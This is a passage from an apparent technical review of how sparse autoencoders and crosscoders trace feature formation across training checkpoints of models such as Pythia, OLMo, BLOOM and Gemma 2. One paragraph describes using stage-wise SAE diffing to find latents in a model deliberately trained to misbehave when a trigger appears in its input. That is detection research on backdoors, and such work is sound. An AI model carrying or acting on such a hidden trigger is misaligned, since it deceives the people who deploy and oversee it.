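*TRAIL-UKB* (2026), a study of a transformer that models people's disease histories, gives a real example of such losses. It trained three SAEs on the same checkpoint and matched their features. Of the 18,802 features with at least 100 activations, counted across all three SAEs, 53.0% appeared in at least two SAEs and 36.8% in all three. A feature therefore had about a 45% chance of a match in any one other SAE. If every feature had that same chance, only about 20% would appear in all three, so the features also differ in how repeatable they are.

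In that study, 58.3% of the features classed as "comorbidity-only" appeared in at least two of the three SAEs, while other context-dependent features recurred less consistently. If the three SAEs had come from successive checkpoints, the comorbidity-only features would have seemed to last longer than the others.

### Fifty persistent latents in Pythia

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, used separately trained SAEs to study how Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M develop. They took seven checkpoints from each model, at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000 (the end of training). For each checkpoint, they trained a TopK SAE with k = 32 on each of four layers. The SAEs had 64 latents per activation dimension, or 49,152 in total for Pythia-160M.

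They matched latents one to one by the correlation of their activations on 20,000 tokens and accepted a match if the correlation was at least 0.5. They counted a latent as alive only if it fired on at least 0.5% of those tokens. This threshold is high, since the average stable latent in the GPT-2 experiments fires on 0.44%. In the final checkpoint of Pythia-160M, 2,408 latents met the threshold, about 1% of the latents in the four dictionaries.

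Stecher and colleagues call a lineage a persistent carrier if it is stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. They found 51 carriers in Pythia-160M and 49 in Pythia-410M, and they argue that these form a scaffold around which the model organizes its other features. By the end of training, 64% of the active latents in Pythia-160M and 53% in Pythia-410M were linked to a carrier, directly or through other latents, by overlaps in the tokens on which they fired.

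At step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, 37 of the 51 carriers in Pythia-160M and 29 of the 49 in Pythia-410M were already present. About a third were weakly active at step 0, when the weights were still random, so they can't initially have reflected anything the model had learned.

The definition of a carrier guarantees part of this result, because a lineage can be stable in four of the six checkpoints only if it begins by step 40,000. Stecher and colleagues report that stricter definitions strengthen the pattern in Pythia-160M. Requiring five checkpoints leaves 43 carriers, 86% of them present by step 1,000. Requiring all six leaves 37, and all of them are present by step 1,000 because a lineage has to be present then to be stable at all six. The number of early carriers is about 37 under all three definitions, so the percentage rises only because the stricter definitions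 exclude carriers that appear later.

They also report that features form, die and reorganize about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. The checkpoint spacing could produce much of this difference, which they don't discuss. If dictionary variation adds a similar number of false births to every comparison, dividing by the number of steps makes the rate look highest where the checkpoints are closest together. The first interval lasts 1,000 steps, and the third, fourth and fifth last 30,000 to 40,000, so births per step would fall 30- to 40-fold even if the model didn't change.

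The undivided counts are better evidence of rapid early change. Stecher and colleagues counted each birth once for every token on which the new latent fired. In Pythia-160M, this gave about 1.29 million events in the first interval, 154,000 in the second and 91,000 in the remaining four combined. Dictionary variation alone probably would not produce such a steep fall, unless SAEs for the earliest checkpoints are much less repeatable than those for later ones. That is plausible, because SAEs for an untrained GPT-2 had few stable latents. Rerunning the SAEs at steps 0 and 1,000 would test this possibility.

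### What the carriers do

To measure how much the carriers matter, Stecher and colleagues removed all of them from all four layers at once and recorded the increase in next-token loss. They then compared this increase with the effect of removing a similar number of other latents. One comparison group contained latents that were broad, meaning that their firing patterns contain those of at least ten others, but that had not lasted long enough to be carriers. The other group contained latents with no such descendants.

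| Latents removed | Pythia-160M: added loss (95% interval) | Pythia-410M: added loss (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent carriers | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Broad but less persistent | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| No descendants | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

The loss is in nats, and Pythia-160M's final loss is about 2.9. In Pythia-410M, the carriers clearly matter more than either comparison group, but in Pythia-160M the intervals for carriers and other broad latents overlap considerably. The paper's claim of a roughly 91-fold gap between carriers and latents without descendants in Pythia-160M is not meaningful, because the ratio's denominator is indistinguishable from zero. The corresponding ratio in Pythia-410M is about two.

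In Pythia-160M, nearly all of the effect comes from carriers that are hard to interpret. A language model gave confident or fairly confident descriptions of 32 of the 51 carriers, and removing those 32 raised the loss by only 0.001. Removing the other 19 raised it by 0.91, though the interval is very wide (0.06 to 2.55). Many of those 19 fire on encoding errors, fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters, or boundaries in HTML. This test therefore gives little support to the idea of a scaffold of recognizable concepts, although the described carriers might matter on text that the test rarely included.

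The ablation results measure what happens in the final model, so they don't depend on matching, although the explanation for them does. Stecher and colleagues attribute the carriers' importance to their long history. But stable latents in GPT-2 also mattered more than unstable ones, and all of those SAEs were trained on a single checkpoint. The carriers may therefore matter because they are repeatable rather than because they have lasted, though this is an inference from the GPT-2 results. A fair test would compare carriers with less persistent latents that reappear equally often when the final checkpoint's SAE is retrained.

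The same alternative explanation applies to their prediction of which latents will last. A classifier that used six properties of latents at step 1,000 ranked future carriers above other latents about 80% of the time in Pythia-160M and 83% in Pythia-410M. How broadly a latent fired was among the most useful properties. However, Lim and colleagues could predict which latents would reappear across seeds from six statistics of a single run, with no change in the model. The Pythia classifier may therefore have learned to recognize repeatable latents rather than important ones. It was also of limited use for picking out individual latents, since only four of its 37 top candidates in Pythia-160M were future carriers, although that is nine times the rate expected by chance.

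### Firing patterns settle before directions

Stecher and colleagues also tracked each carrier's firing pattern (its activations on the 20,000 tokens) separately from its decoder vector. At step 1,000, the firing patterns already correlated strongly with those at the end of training, but the decoder vectors had nearly random cosines with their final versions. These cosines rose over the rest of training. They conclude that a feature's function settles first, and that most of training goes into adjusting the direction that represents it.

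To test whether the direction matters, they replaced each carrier's final decoder vector with its version from step 1,000. This raised the loss by 0.96 in Pythia-160M and 0.61 in Pythia-410M, slightly more than removing the carriers entirely, so the early decoder vectors cannot replace the final ones. Replacing the encoder vectors instead raised the loss by 0.58 and 0.44.

The matching rule probably exaggerates how much more stable firing patterns are than decoder directions. A lineage continues only if the firing patterns of successive latents have a correlation of at least 0.5, but their decoder vectors can differ by any amount. If a feature kept its direction but changed its firing pattern, its lineage would end and it would drop out of the results. Stecher and colleagues don't raise this point. Repeating the matching with decoder vectors would show whether there are many such features.

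Selection can't easily explain why the cosines rise during training. If the cosines were low only because dictionaries vary, they should be about equally low at every checkpoint. The rise suggests that the model's directions move, but the size of the movement is uncertain without a baseline. To get one, the researchers would need to match features by firing pattern between two SAEs trained on the same checkpoint, then measure the cosines between the matched features' decoder vectors.

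*Learning to Read Out* offers some evidence that doesn't involve matching latents. At step 1,000, Pythia-1B wrongly gave "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". Applying the output matrix from the end of training to the same internal state made "are" more likely. The early model had therefore encoded that the subject was plural before it could use this information in its output, which fits the idea that function comes first. But since the final output matrix worked on the early state, at least this information didn't lie in a completely unrelated direction.

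### Training budget and seed controls

The SAEs in the Pythia study had very little training. The main text gives 4,000 steps of 64 activations, or 256,000 in total, while an appendix gives the standard amount as 128,000. Paulo and Belrose trained on 8 billion tokens, more than 30,000 times as many. Ghosh and colleagues, using a different model, found only 2% of latents shared with their reference SAE after 5 million tokens, so reruns of the Pythia study's SAEs would probably differ considerably.

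Restricting the comparison to frequent latents reduces this problem. A latent that fires on 0.5% of tokens would fire about 1,300 times in 256,000 activations, which gives training some examples to learn from. Frequent latents also tend to agree better across seeds. The training budget is therefore a stronger reason to doubt the reported births and deaths of less frequent latents than to doubt the existence of a few very broad ones.

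Stecher and colleagues repeated their analysis with three additional seeds for Pythia-160M and two for Pythia-410M, and with SAEs trained for longer. The number of carriers varied by at most 12% across seeds. Latents that were broad from the start made up at least 70% of carriers in every run, and in Pythia-410M the carriers always mattered more than broad latents that were less persistent. In the appendix, they call the additional runs "independent initialisations", which could refer to the SAEs or to Pythia itself.

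These controls compare counts, proportions and ablation effects, but they don't show that the 51 carriers from one seed are the same features as the carriers from another. A stable count is weak evidence of that. If chance alone determined which of several thousand latents survived, about 51 would still survive each time, with a standard deviation of about 7, or 14%. So we might see variation of up to 12% even if the carriers were different in every run. The consistent ablation results do suggest that carriers are a similar kind of latent each time.

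Two more experiments would address these doubts, but Stecher and colleagues mention neither in their list of limitations. One would match the carriers found with different SAE seeds on the same checkpoints. The other would train seven SAEs on the final checkpoint alone and analyse them as if they came from seven stages of training. Every birth and death in the second experiment would be false, and the number of carriers would measure how many latents persist only because SAE training is repeatable.

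### Layer 11 of Pythia-160M

None of the 51 carriers is in layer 11, the last layer of Pythia-160M. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the number of active latents there fell from 612 to 39. A comparison of dictionaries would record this as a mass extinction of features. Stecher and colleagues examined the layer's activations directly, without an SAE, and found that the layer really had changed:

| | Step 40,000 | Step 80,000 | Step 120,000 | Step 143,000 |
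|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 11: mean activation length | 93.9 | 62.0 | 98.8 | 108.0 |
| Layer 11: largest single value | 138 | 108 | 15.3 | 15.0 |
| Layer 11: effective rank | 85 | 84 | 28 | 13 |
| Layer 11: active latents | 578 | 612 | 39 | 37 |
| Layer 8: mean activation length | 55.9 | 40.1 | 29.1 | 24.5 |
| Layer 8: effective rank | 98 | 78 | 73 | 78 |
| Layer 8: active latents | 791 | 731 | 568 | 673 |

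In layer 8, the activations became shorter while their effective rank, the approximate number of dimensions they fill, stayed about the same. In layer 11, they became longer, their extreme values disappeared, and they came to fill far fewer dimensions. These measurements involve no dictionary, so retraining an SAE can't explain them. The model's overall loss kept falling, so a performance test would not have revealed these changes.

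The SAE also stopped working. The model did worse when the researchers replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions than when they replaced every activation with the average one. On a scale where the average activation scores 0 and the original activations score 1, the SAE scored −0.33. An SAE trained the same way at the last layer of Pythia-410M scored +0.33.

The loss of 573 latents is therefore not evidence that the model lost 573 concepts. Layer 11 is the last layer, so everything the model uses to predict the next token has to pass through it. Because the predictions continued to improve, the information they depend on must still have been there, in a form this SAE couldn't represent. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on the activations, could test whether particular concepts remained.

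Stecher and colleagues conclude that the collapse comes from the layer rather than from too little SAE training. Their evidence is a longer run with 1.28 million activations, which had 38 active latents instead of 37 and raised the score from −0.33 to 0.01. The nearly identical count supports their conclusion, but the run was still short compared with those in most other studies. Low dimensionality can't be the whole explanation, because layer 11 of Pythia-410M had an effective rank of only 6 and its SAE scored +0.58. A failure of SAE training also remains possible, since 32 active latents should be more than enough to describe activations that mostly fill 13 dimensions. A run with 100 million activations would be a better test.

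The researchers suggest a more specific cause. By the end of training, 84% of the variation in layer 11 lay in the directions the model's output matrix is most sensitive to, but only 39% of the active latents' variation did. This shows that the dictionary fitted the layer badly, but it doesn't explain why training failed to move the latents into those directions.

### Comparing types of latents

*How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* sorts latents by language instead of matching them across dictionaries. It studies five Japanese–English models, with 150 million to 3.7 billion parameters, and trains a separate TopK SAE for each checkpoint and layer. Each SAE has 32,768 latents and is trained on 100 million tokens, half in each language. A latent counts as English or Japanese if more than 90% of its strong activations occur in that language, and as mixed otherwise.

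They also measure how far the tokens that activate a latent share a meaning:

monosemanticity = 1 − (entropy over groups of similar tokens) / (entropy over individual tokens).

If 50% of a latent's activations are on "dog", 40% on "cat" and 10% on "hat", and "dog" and "cat" form one group, the score is about 0.66. A latent that fires on many different tokens with similar meanings scores close to 1.

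At first, most latents in the 14th layer of the largest model were mixed, firing on unrelated tokens in both languages, and so had low monosemanticity. After about 400 million training tokens, more latents were specific to one language and their meanings were more coherent. After about 4 billion tokens, the share of mixed latents rose again, but many now responded to translations, such as "ritual" and its Japanese equivalent. The researchers conclude that the model learned each language separately before connecting them.

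Seed dependence affects this conclusion less than it affects a lineage, because the conclusion depends on the proportion of latents that are mixed. Two SAEs could learn entirely different latents for one checkpoint and still give the same result if that proportion were the same. The study reports no reruns, so we don't know how much the proportion normally varies. But separately trained SAEs for different layers showed the same early decline in mixed latents, and random differences between seeds are unlikely to have produced the same pattern across layers.

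A bias shared by all the SAEs could still affect the curve. The researchers chose the learning rate for each model using only its last checkpoint, then used that rate for every checkpoint. If that rate worked less well for early checkpoints, the incoherent early latents might partly reflect poor SAE training. The paper doesn't address this, and tuning the learning rate separately for one early SAE would show whether it matters.

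In an earlier version of the work, *How LLMs Learn*, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) based one claim on smaller samples. They sorted the first 100 latents at each of six checkpoints by hand and found that latents for single tokens became common before latents for broader concepts. They acknowledge that sorting by hand is subjective. With 100 latents, a measured share of 30% also has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, not counting variation between seeds.

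The later paper also tests the latents without comparing dictionaries. It uses the SAE for the fully trained 3.7-billion-parameter model to isolate what 5,000 mixed latents contribute at layer 14, then adds a tenth of that contribution to the same layer of a checkpoint from about 40 billion tokens into training. This lowered the checkpoint's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, from 22.43 to 21.96. Adding English latents lowered it to 22.28 and Japanese latents to 22.17. Mixed latents helped more with English text than English latents did. These results support the claim that late bilingual representations are useful, but the paper doesn't report whether the three groups fired equally often or strongly. If mixed latents fired more, they would have transferred more of the finished model's activity.

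### One dictionary read backwards

In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) also describe how features emerge during training, but they trained a single small SAE on the final checkpoint of Pythia-12B and applied it to 25 checkpoints. The SAE had 512 latents, only one of which could be active at a time, and 211 fired at least once during training. The data were 26,074 exam questions, each represented by the model's state at the last token.

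Fewer than 3% of the labelled concepts were active during the first 1,000 steps, and more than 99% were active at the end. The share fell by 32 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, then rose by 56 points over the next 10,000. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the model may have reorganized its features or temporarily learned less effectively.

Using one fixed dictionary across checkpoints prevents seed differences from making features seem to appear or disappear, but the dictionary may fit earlier checkpoints badly. If an earlier checkpoint represented a concept in a different direction, the concept would look absent. If directions keep changing long after firing patterns settle, as results from the smaller Pythia models suggest, the curve may show when the final directions appeared rather than when the model first represented the concepts.

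Allowing only one active latent makes the curve more sensitive to such shifts. If all the activations at a checkpoint moved in a common direction, the same few latents could be selected on almost every question, and the rest would seem to vanish. That could produce a dip like the one at step 30,000 without any loss of knowledge. This explanation is an inference, and Sawmya and colleagues report no test that would rule it out. Training another SAE on the step 30,000 checkpoint could help test it. If that SAE found latents for the missing subjects, the concepts were probably still present at that step.

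## Comparing checkpoints with one shared dictionary

Latents don't need to be matched after training if each one, such as latent 500, stands for the same thing at every checkpoint. Researchers have tried three ways to achieve this. Sawmya and colleagues trained a dictionary on Pythia-12B's last checkpoint and applied it unchanged to the others. Other groups train a dictionary on one checkpoint and adjust it for each checkpoint that follows, or train one set of latents on all the checkpoints together. All three methods avoid the false appearances and disappearances of features that come from matching separate dictionaries, but each introduces its own kind of error.

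### A dictionary fixed on one checkpoint

A fixed dictionary contains only directions that were useful for the checkpoint it was trained on. If another checkpoint represents a new concept, the dictionary has no latent for it, so the concept ends up in the reconstruction error or appears as a mixture of latents that normally respond to other things.

A concept can also seem to vanish because its direction has changed. Suppose a latent's encoder vector has length one and points in the direction of a concept with strength 2, and the latent fires when its reading exceeds 1.2. The reading starts at 2, so the latent fires. If further training rotates the concept's direction by 60 degrees, the reading falls to 2 × cos 60° = 1 and the latent stops firing, even though the model represents the concept as strongly as before.

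The risk depends on how different the two models are. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) used SAEs trained on a base model to reconstruct the activations of its chat version. This worked well for Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B but not for the first version of Gemma 2B. Even an SAE with low average reconstruction error can still miss a concept that appears on few tokens, because such a concept hardly affects the average.

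Pretraining checkpoints can differ from each other much more than a base model differs from its chat version. The output-matrix SAE in *Learning to Read Out* was trained on the last checkpoint, where it explained 79% of the variance, but it failed to reconstruct early checkpoints. When reconstruction fails, an inactive latent gives almost no information about the concept, so a study with a fixed dictionary should report explained variance at every checkpoint.

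### A dictionary handed from one checkpoint to the next

Fine-tuning the dictionary for each checkpoint lets it track feature directions as they change. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces SAE-Track, which starts each checkpoint's SAE from the weights of the previous checkpoint's SAE. Latents keep their indices, and each new SAE needs less training than one started from random weights.

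Anthropic's *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024) applies the same idea to a model trained to misbehave when its input contains a trigger. It starts with an SAE trained on the original model and ordinary text, then fine-tunes that SAE in two steps, one that switches to the new model and one that adds the new text. Running the steps in both orders helps separate the effects of the model and the text. If a latent's decoder vector turns sharply when the model changes in both orders, the latent may reflect something the new training introduced.

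When an SAE inherits its weights from an earlier one, its features can look more persistent than they are, much as a shared starting point made archetypal SAEs look repeatable. A latent whose concept has disappeared may stay near its old direction simply because a short round of fine-tuning did little to move it. How far a latent turns also depends on the learning rate and the length of the fine-tuning, so the angle is hard to interpret without measuring how far latents turn when the model stays the same.

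Comparing consecutive checkpoints can also miss a large change. If a decoder vector has a cosine of 0.95 with its predecessor at every step, the feature looks almost unchanged in each comparison. But a cosine of 0.95 is an angle of about 18 degrees, and five such turns in the same direction add up to about 91 degrees. The latent would keep its number even though its decoder vector had become nearly perpendicular to the original.

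### How a crosscoder works

A crosscoder, a design that Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats all checkpoints equally. It reads the same token's activation vectors from every checkpoint and combines them into one code:

z = σ(Σ_c E_c x_c + a)

x̂_c = D_c z + b_c

Here x_c is the activation at checkpoint c. Each checkpoint has its own encoder E_c, decoder D_c and constants b_c, but they all share the code z. Training reduces

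Σ_c ‖x_c − x̂_c‖² + λ Σ_c Σ_i z_i ‖d_i,c‖,

where d_i,c is latent i's decoder vector for checkpoint c. The second term charges each latent for how much it adds to each reconstruction. If a latent doesn't help to reconstruct a checkpoint, shrinking its decoder vector there saves the charge at no cost. The length of the decoder vector, its norm, should therefore show how strongly the checkpoint represents the feature.

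For two checkpoints, the usual summary is the relative decoder norm,

‖d_i,2‖ / (‖d_i,1‖ + ‖d_i,2‖),

which is 0 for a latent that only the first checkpoint uses, 1 for one that only the second uses, and 0.5 for one they use equally. A latent with norms of 0.2 and 0.6 scores 0.75. Only such ratios are meaningful. Doubling a latent's activations and halving all its decoder vectors leaves every reconstruction the same, so a norm of 0.6 means nothing by itself.

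Because a crosscoder's code is shared, a latent's direction and strength can differ between checkpoints, but its activation on a given token can't. Some designs make an exception by switching a latent off at checkpoints where its decoder vector is short. If a concept covers only dogs at first and all pets later, the crosscoder has to use separate latents or a single latent that fits both checkpoints imperfectly. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that, when comparing base and chat models, they can't tell a new concept from an old one that now fires on different inputs.

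A latent for a concept that appears late in training can still have a nonzero decoder vector at earlier checkpoints. Once the latent activations are fixed, the best decoder for each checkpoint is a fit to that checkpoint's activations. Suppose that only the final model represents "animal", and a latent fires on "lion", "wolf" and "horse". An early model might represent only the individual words, but an early decoder vector can still improve the reconstruction by pointing toward the model's average activation on those three words. A short decoder vector at an early checkpoint is therefore weak evidence that the concept was already forming.

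### Thirty-two checkpoints of Pythia

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 of the 154 public checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Twenty of the 32 come from before step 10,000, because the models change quickly early in training. The main crosscoder for Pythia-160M has 98,304 latents and takes activations from the sixth layer, and the one for Pythia-6.9B has 32,768 latents and takes activations from the sixteenth. They trained both on 800 million tokens.

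Most latents developed in one of two ways. Some were present at step 0, when the weights were random, weakened and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Others began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various later times. Most of the second kind had a decoder norm above 0.3 at more than 60% of the checkpoints. Only 21 of the 32 checkpoints (66%) are at step 1,000 or later, so these latents lasted for nearly all the rest of training.

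Decoder vectors from before step 1,000 were nearly perpendicular to those from after it. The vectors then turned more slowly, and their final directions still resembled those from just after step 1,000. Stecher and colleagues also found that directions move during training, but they had to compare separately trained dictionaries, which differ even when the model is unchanged. A crosscoder fits all its decoders to the same code, which makes this source of noise much smaller.

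More complex features tended to peak later. Ge and colleagues had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 latents from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a rich theme across varied contexts). The ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with peak time, so complexity explains about a tenth of the variation in timing. They also used simple rules to identify particular kinds of latent in Pythia-6.9B, and these appeared in a clearer order. Latents that respond to the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction latents, which continue a sequence by copying what followed the same token earlier, appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

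To find out which latents affect behaviour, Ge and colleagues used the gradient of the model's score on a task to estimate how much each latent contributes, then removed the top latents and measured the score again. One task used sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where the verb must agree with "teachers", not "desk". Removing a few dozen of the 98,304 latents disrupted performance at checkpoints throughout training, and keeping only a few dozen largely restored it. Latents for plural nouns contributed first. Latents marking the phrase between subject and verb later contributed more, and three of these were each the largest contributor at different points in training.

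Ge and colleagues also checked decoder norms against linear probes. For each latent in a smaller crosscoder with 6,144 latents, they trained a probe at every checkpoint to predict from that checkpoint's activations whether the latent fires. The average correlation between decoder norm and probe error was −0.87, so latents with longer decoder vectors were easier to read from the model. This is good evidence that the norms track something real, but part of the correlation may come from the contrast between the first few checkpoints, where most of these features are absent, and all the later ones. Recalculating the correlation using only checkpoints after step 1,000 would be more informative.

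### Three checkpoints at a time

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) compared fewer checkpoints in more models. They used versions of Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual model BLOOM with about a billion parameters each, and chose checkpoints where grammatical accuracy or the activations changed sharply. The Pythia checkpoints came after 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens. They trained crosscoders on two or three checkpoints at once. Each crosscoder had 16,384 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens.

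Instead of relying on decoder norms, they measured each latent's effect on choosing the right verb. The score for a sentence is

m = log p(wrong verb) − log p(right verb),

and the latent's indirect effect, IE, is how much m rises when its activation is set to zero. Their relative indirect effect for two checkpoints is

|IE₂| / (|IE₁| + |IE₂|).

A latent with effects of 0.1 and 0.3 scores 0.75. With three checkpoints, each gets its own share of the total. Because the score uses absolute values, a latent that helps at one of two checkpoints and does equal harm at the other scores 0.5, the same as one that helps equally at both.

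Computing every effect by removal would take too long, so Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients. To check the estimates, they removed the ten most important latents for each task one at a time. The ranking by relative indirect effect had an average rank correlation of 0.95 with the ranking by actual removal in both Pythia and OLMo, compared with 0.79 and 0.84 for relative decoder norm. Decoder norm is therefore a useful guide to which latents matter for a particular behaviour, but relative indirect effect is a better one.

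In Pythia and OLMo, early latents tended to respond to particular word fragments and later ones to grammatical categories. After 1 billion training tokens, Pythia used latents for the ending "-ans" and the word "woman". By 4 billion, it had one for plural nouns that refer to people. New latents continued to gain importance between 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. Accuracy had already levelled off, so a benchmark would not have shown these changes.

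In BLOOM, many early latents were specific to one language, such as one for main verbs in English. Later latents often covered several languages, including one for "boss" in English, French, Hindi, Portuguese and Spanish. The overlap between the languages' ten most important latents was greatest at the last checkpoint, though for four of the six languages it had dipped partway through training. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* reached a similar conclusion with separately trained SAEs. Because the two methods make different errors, their agreement is better evidence than either result alone that models learn languages separately before connecting them.

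Some latents have odd histories, such as a Pythia latent for "man" whose relative effect is 0.52 at 1 billion tokens, 0.01 at 4 billion and 0.46 at 286 billion. At 4 billion tokens, the model may have relied on other latents for the task, or the crosscoder may have described the same information with different latents. The model probably did not lose its representation of "man" and then regain it.

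### How a shared concept comes to look new

Minder and colleagues studied this second possibility in crosscoders for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They examined latents with a decoder vector for the chat model and almost none for the base model, which earlier work had interpreted as concepts learned in chat training. They found two ways the L1 penalty can produce such latents for concepts that both models have.

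One is complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and a latent fires at strength 1 whenever the concept is present. If the latent's decoder vector has norm n in a model where the concept has strength s, it adds

(s − n)² + λn

to the loss. The best n is s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.8, the chat norm is 0.6 and the base norm is 0. The concept looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model represents it at almost a third of the strength. The missing part goes into the base model's reconstruction error.

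The other is latent decoupling. A crosscoder can describe a shared concept with one latent that has a decoder vector of norm 1 in each model, which adds 2λ to the loss when the latent fires at strength 1. Or it can use two latents that fire on the same tokens, one with a decoder vector only for the chat model and one only for the base model. Each of these adds λ, so the total penalty is the same and doesn't push training towards the single shared latent, which is the accurate description. Minder and colleagues found such pairs in their L1 crosscoder, with a cosine of 1 between the two latents' directions.

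### Latent scaling and BatchTopK

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues take a latent's chat decoder vector and ask how much of it they would need to add to reconstruct the base model's activations. This amount is

β_base = the β that minimizes Σ ‖β z_i d_i,chat − x_base‖²,

summed over tokens. They calculate β_chat in the same way from the chat model's activations and divide the first by the second. A ratio near 0 means that the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. In the shrinkage example, β_base is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 and β_chat is 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67, so the ratio is 0.3. It recovers the concept's true relative strength even though the crosscoder set the base decoder vector to zero.

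Minder and colleagues call this method latent scaling. Applying it to the reconstruction error instead of the full activations shows whether a latent is affected by shrinkage, because the lost information ends up in the error. Applying it to the reconstruction reveals decoupling, because the reconstruction already contains the concept if other latents encode it. They count a latent as specific to the chat model if the ratio is below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction.

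Their L1 crosscoder had 3,176 latents that looked exclusive to the chat model because the base decoder norm was at most a fifth of the chat decoder norm. Most failed the test. For some, the error ratio reached about 0.5, and the reconstruction ratios overlapped with those of ordinary shared latents.

The remedy was to replace the L1 penalty with the BatchTopK rule, which keeps a fixed number of latents per batch. Nothing then pushes the base decoder vector to zero, so in the shrinkage example its norm would be 0.3, compared with 1 for the chat model. The rule also discourages decoupling, because two latents would use two of the limited places when one would do. With both crosscoders set to about 100 active latents per token, most of the BatchTopK latents that looked exclusive to the chat model passed the test. Minder and colleagues found similar effects in Llama 3 models and in models trained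 further for reasoning and medicine.

The researchers also tested the latents' effects by adding selected latents' chat contributions to the base model's activations, running the remaining layers of the chat model, and measuring how much closer the predictions came to those of the real chat model. In both the L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders, adding all the latents closed 78% of the gap over the first nine response tokens they measured and 59% over whole responses. They then took the 3,176 latents that looked most specific to the chat model and split them in half by relative decoder norm. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the more specific half closed 50% of the early gap and the other half only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the half that looked more specific did no better than the other, but splitting the latents by latent scaling instead gave a half that nearly matched BatchTopK's result.

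The BatchTopK latents were also easy to describe. One responds when a user states something false, and another responds to questions about the model's own experiences and feelings. However, over whole responses, the reconstruction error accounted for at least as much of the difference between the models as the dictionary did. A change that appears in no latent may therefore be in the part of the activations that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct.

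### The same errors between checkpoints

Bayazit and colleagues used the L1 penalty, so some of their checkpoint-specific latents may result from shrinkage or decoupling. Their causal measure doesn't rule this out. If the crosscoder has shrunk a latent's decoder vector to zero at one checkpoint, removing the latent there changes nothing, so its indirect effect is zero whether or not the model has the concept. One Pythia latent, which responds to compound nouns in scientific writing, has relative effects of 0, 1 and 0, as if the model used it only at 4 billion tokens. Latent scaling at the other two checkpoints would show whether the feature was absent there.

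Ge and colleagues used a different penalty, which levels off for large contributions, so unlike L1, it doesn't shrink strong latents. Near zero it rises as steeply as L1, so it can still remove weak contributions. The penalty is the sum of a separate term for each checkpoint, so one latent that covers two periods of training adds the same penalty as two latents that cover one period each, which is the condition that allows decoupling.

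Ge and colleagues argue that crosscoders should rarely split a shared feature, because splitting uses latents that could improve the reconstruction elsewhere. This reasoning is sound but has less force for wider dictionaries, and their main crosscoder has 128 latents per activation dimension. They did see some splitting among very active latents. The probe test also counts against widespread decoupling, since a probe could still detect a decoupled feature at checkpoints where its latent has a short decoder vector, but they ran that test on a crosscoder one sixteenth as wide.

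The agreement task may be an example. Three latents take turns as the largest contributor, and two of them mark the end of the phrase between subject and verb, one more accurately than the other. Ge and colleagues interpret this as the model replacing one component with a better one. A crosscoder could also produce a similar pattern by splitting a single, gradually improving feature between two latents. Splitting would be more likely if latent scaling found that the later latent's direction was already present when the earlier one was dominant.

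### Three kinds of dictionary for one output matrix

*Learning to Read Out* compares a shared dictionary directly with the alternatives. It studies a model's output matrix, which has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary, and fits crosscoders to these rows at 32 checkpoints. No text is needed, and a row always belongs to the same token, so the inputs line up exactly across training. These are the results for Pythia-160M:

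| Dictionary | Latents | Explained variance | Latents active per row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder for all 32 checkpoints | 8,192 | 0.78 | 2.5% |
| SAE for the last checkpoint | 8,192 | 0.79 (last checkpoint only) | 13.3% |
| Separate SAE for each checkpoint | 8,192 each | 0.73 to 0.82 | 11.3% to 14.0% |
| Wider crosscoder for all 32 | 24,576 | 0.92 | 1.2% |

At equal width, the crosscoder reconstructs about as well as the separate SAEs while using far fewer latents at a time. It has 403 million parameters, the same as 32 separate SAEs. Training settings may partly explain the difference in sparsity. The crosscoders trained for three times as many passes through the data as the SAEs, and the SAE for the last checkpoint had a sparsity weight only one sixth as large. When Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders and separate SAEs on activations with identical settings, the two had similar sparsity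 and explained variance. Sharing a dictionary therefore does little harm to reconstruction, but the large gain in sparsity may not carry over to activations.

The crosscoder also worked on eight checkpoints it had not been trained on. For each one, the researchers blended the encoders and decoders of the neighbouring checkpoints, and in Pythia-160M the explained variance stayed within 0.011 of the level for the training checkpoints. All eight come from step 10,000 or later, after the fastest changes, so this test doesn't cover the period when a shared dictionary is most likely to fit badly.

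### Histories that depend on the settings

The same study sorted latents by how their decoder norms change through training. In Pythia-160M, the proportions depended heavily on the sparsity weight:

| Latents | Sparsity weight | Fade early | Persist | Emerge late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 0.3 | 46% | 1% | 53% |
| 8,192 | 1.0 | 28% | 43% | 28% |
| 8,192 | 1.8 | 7% | 83% | 10% |
| 24,576 | 0.3 | 43% | 7% | 50% |

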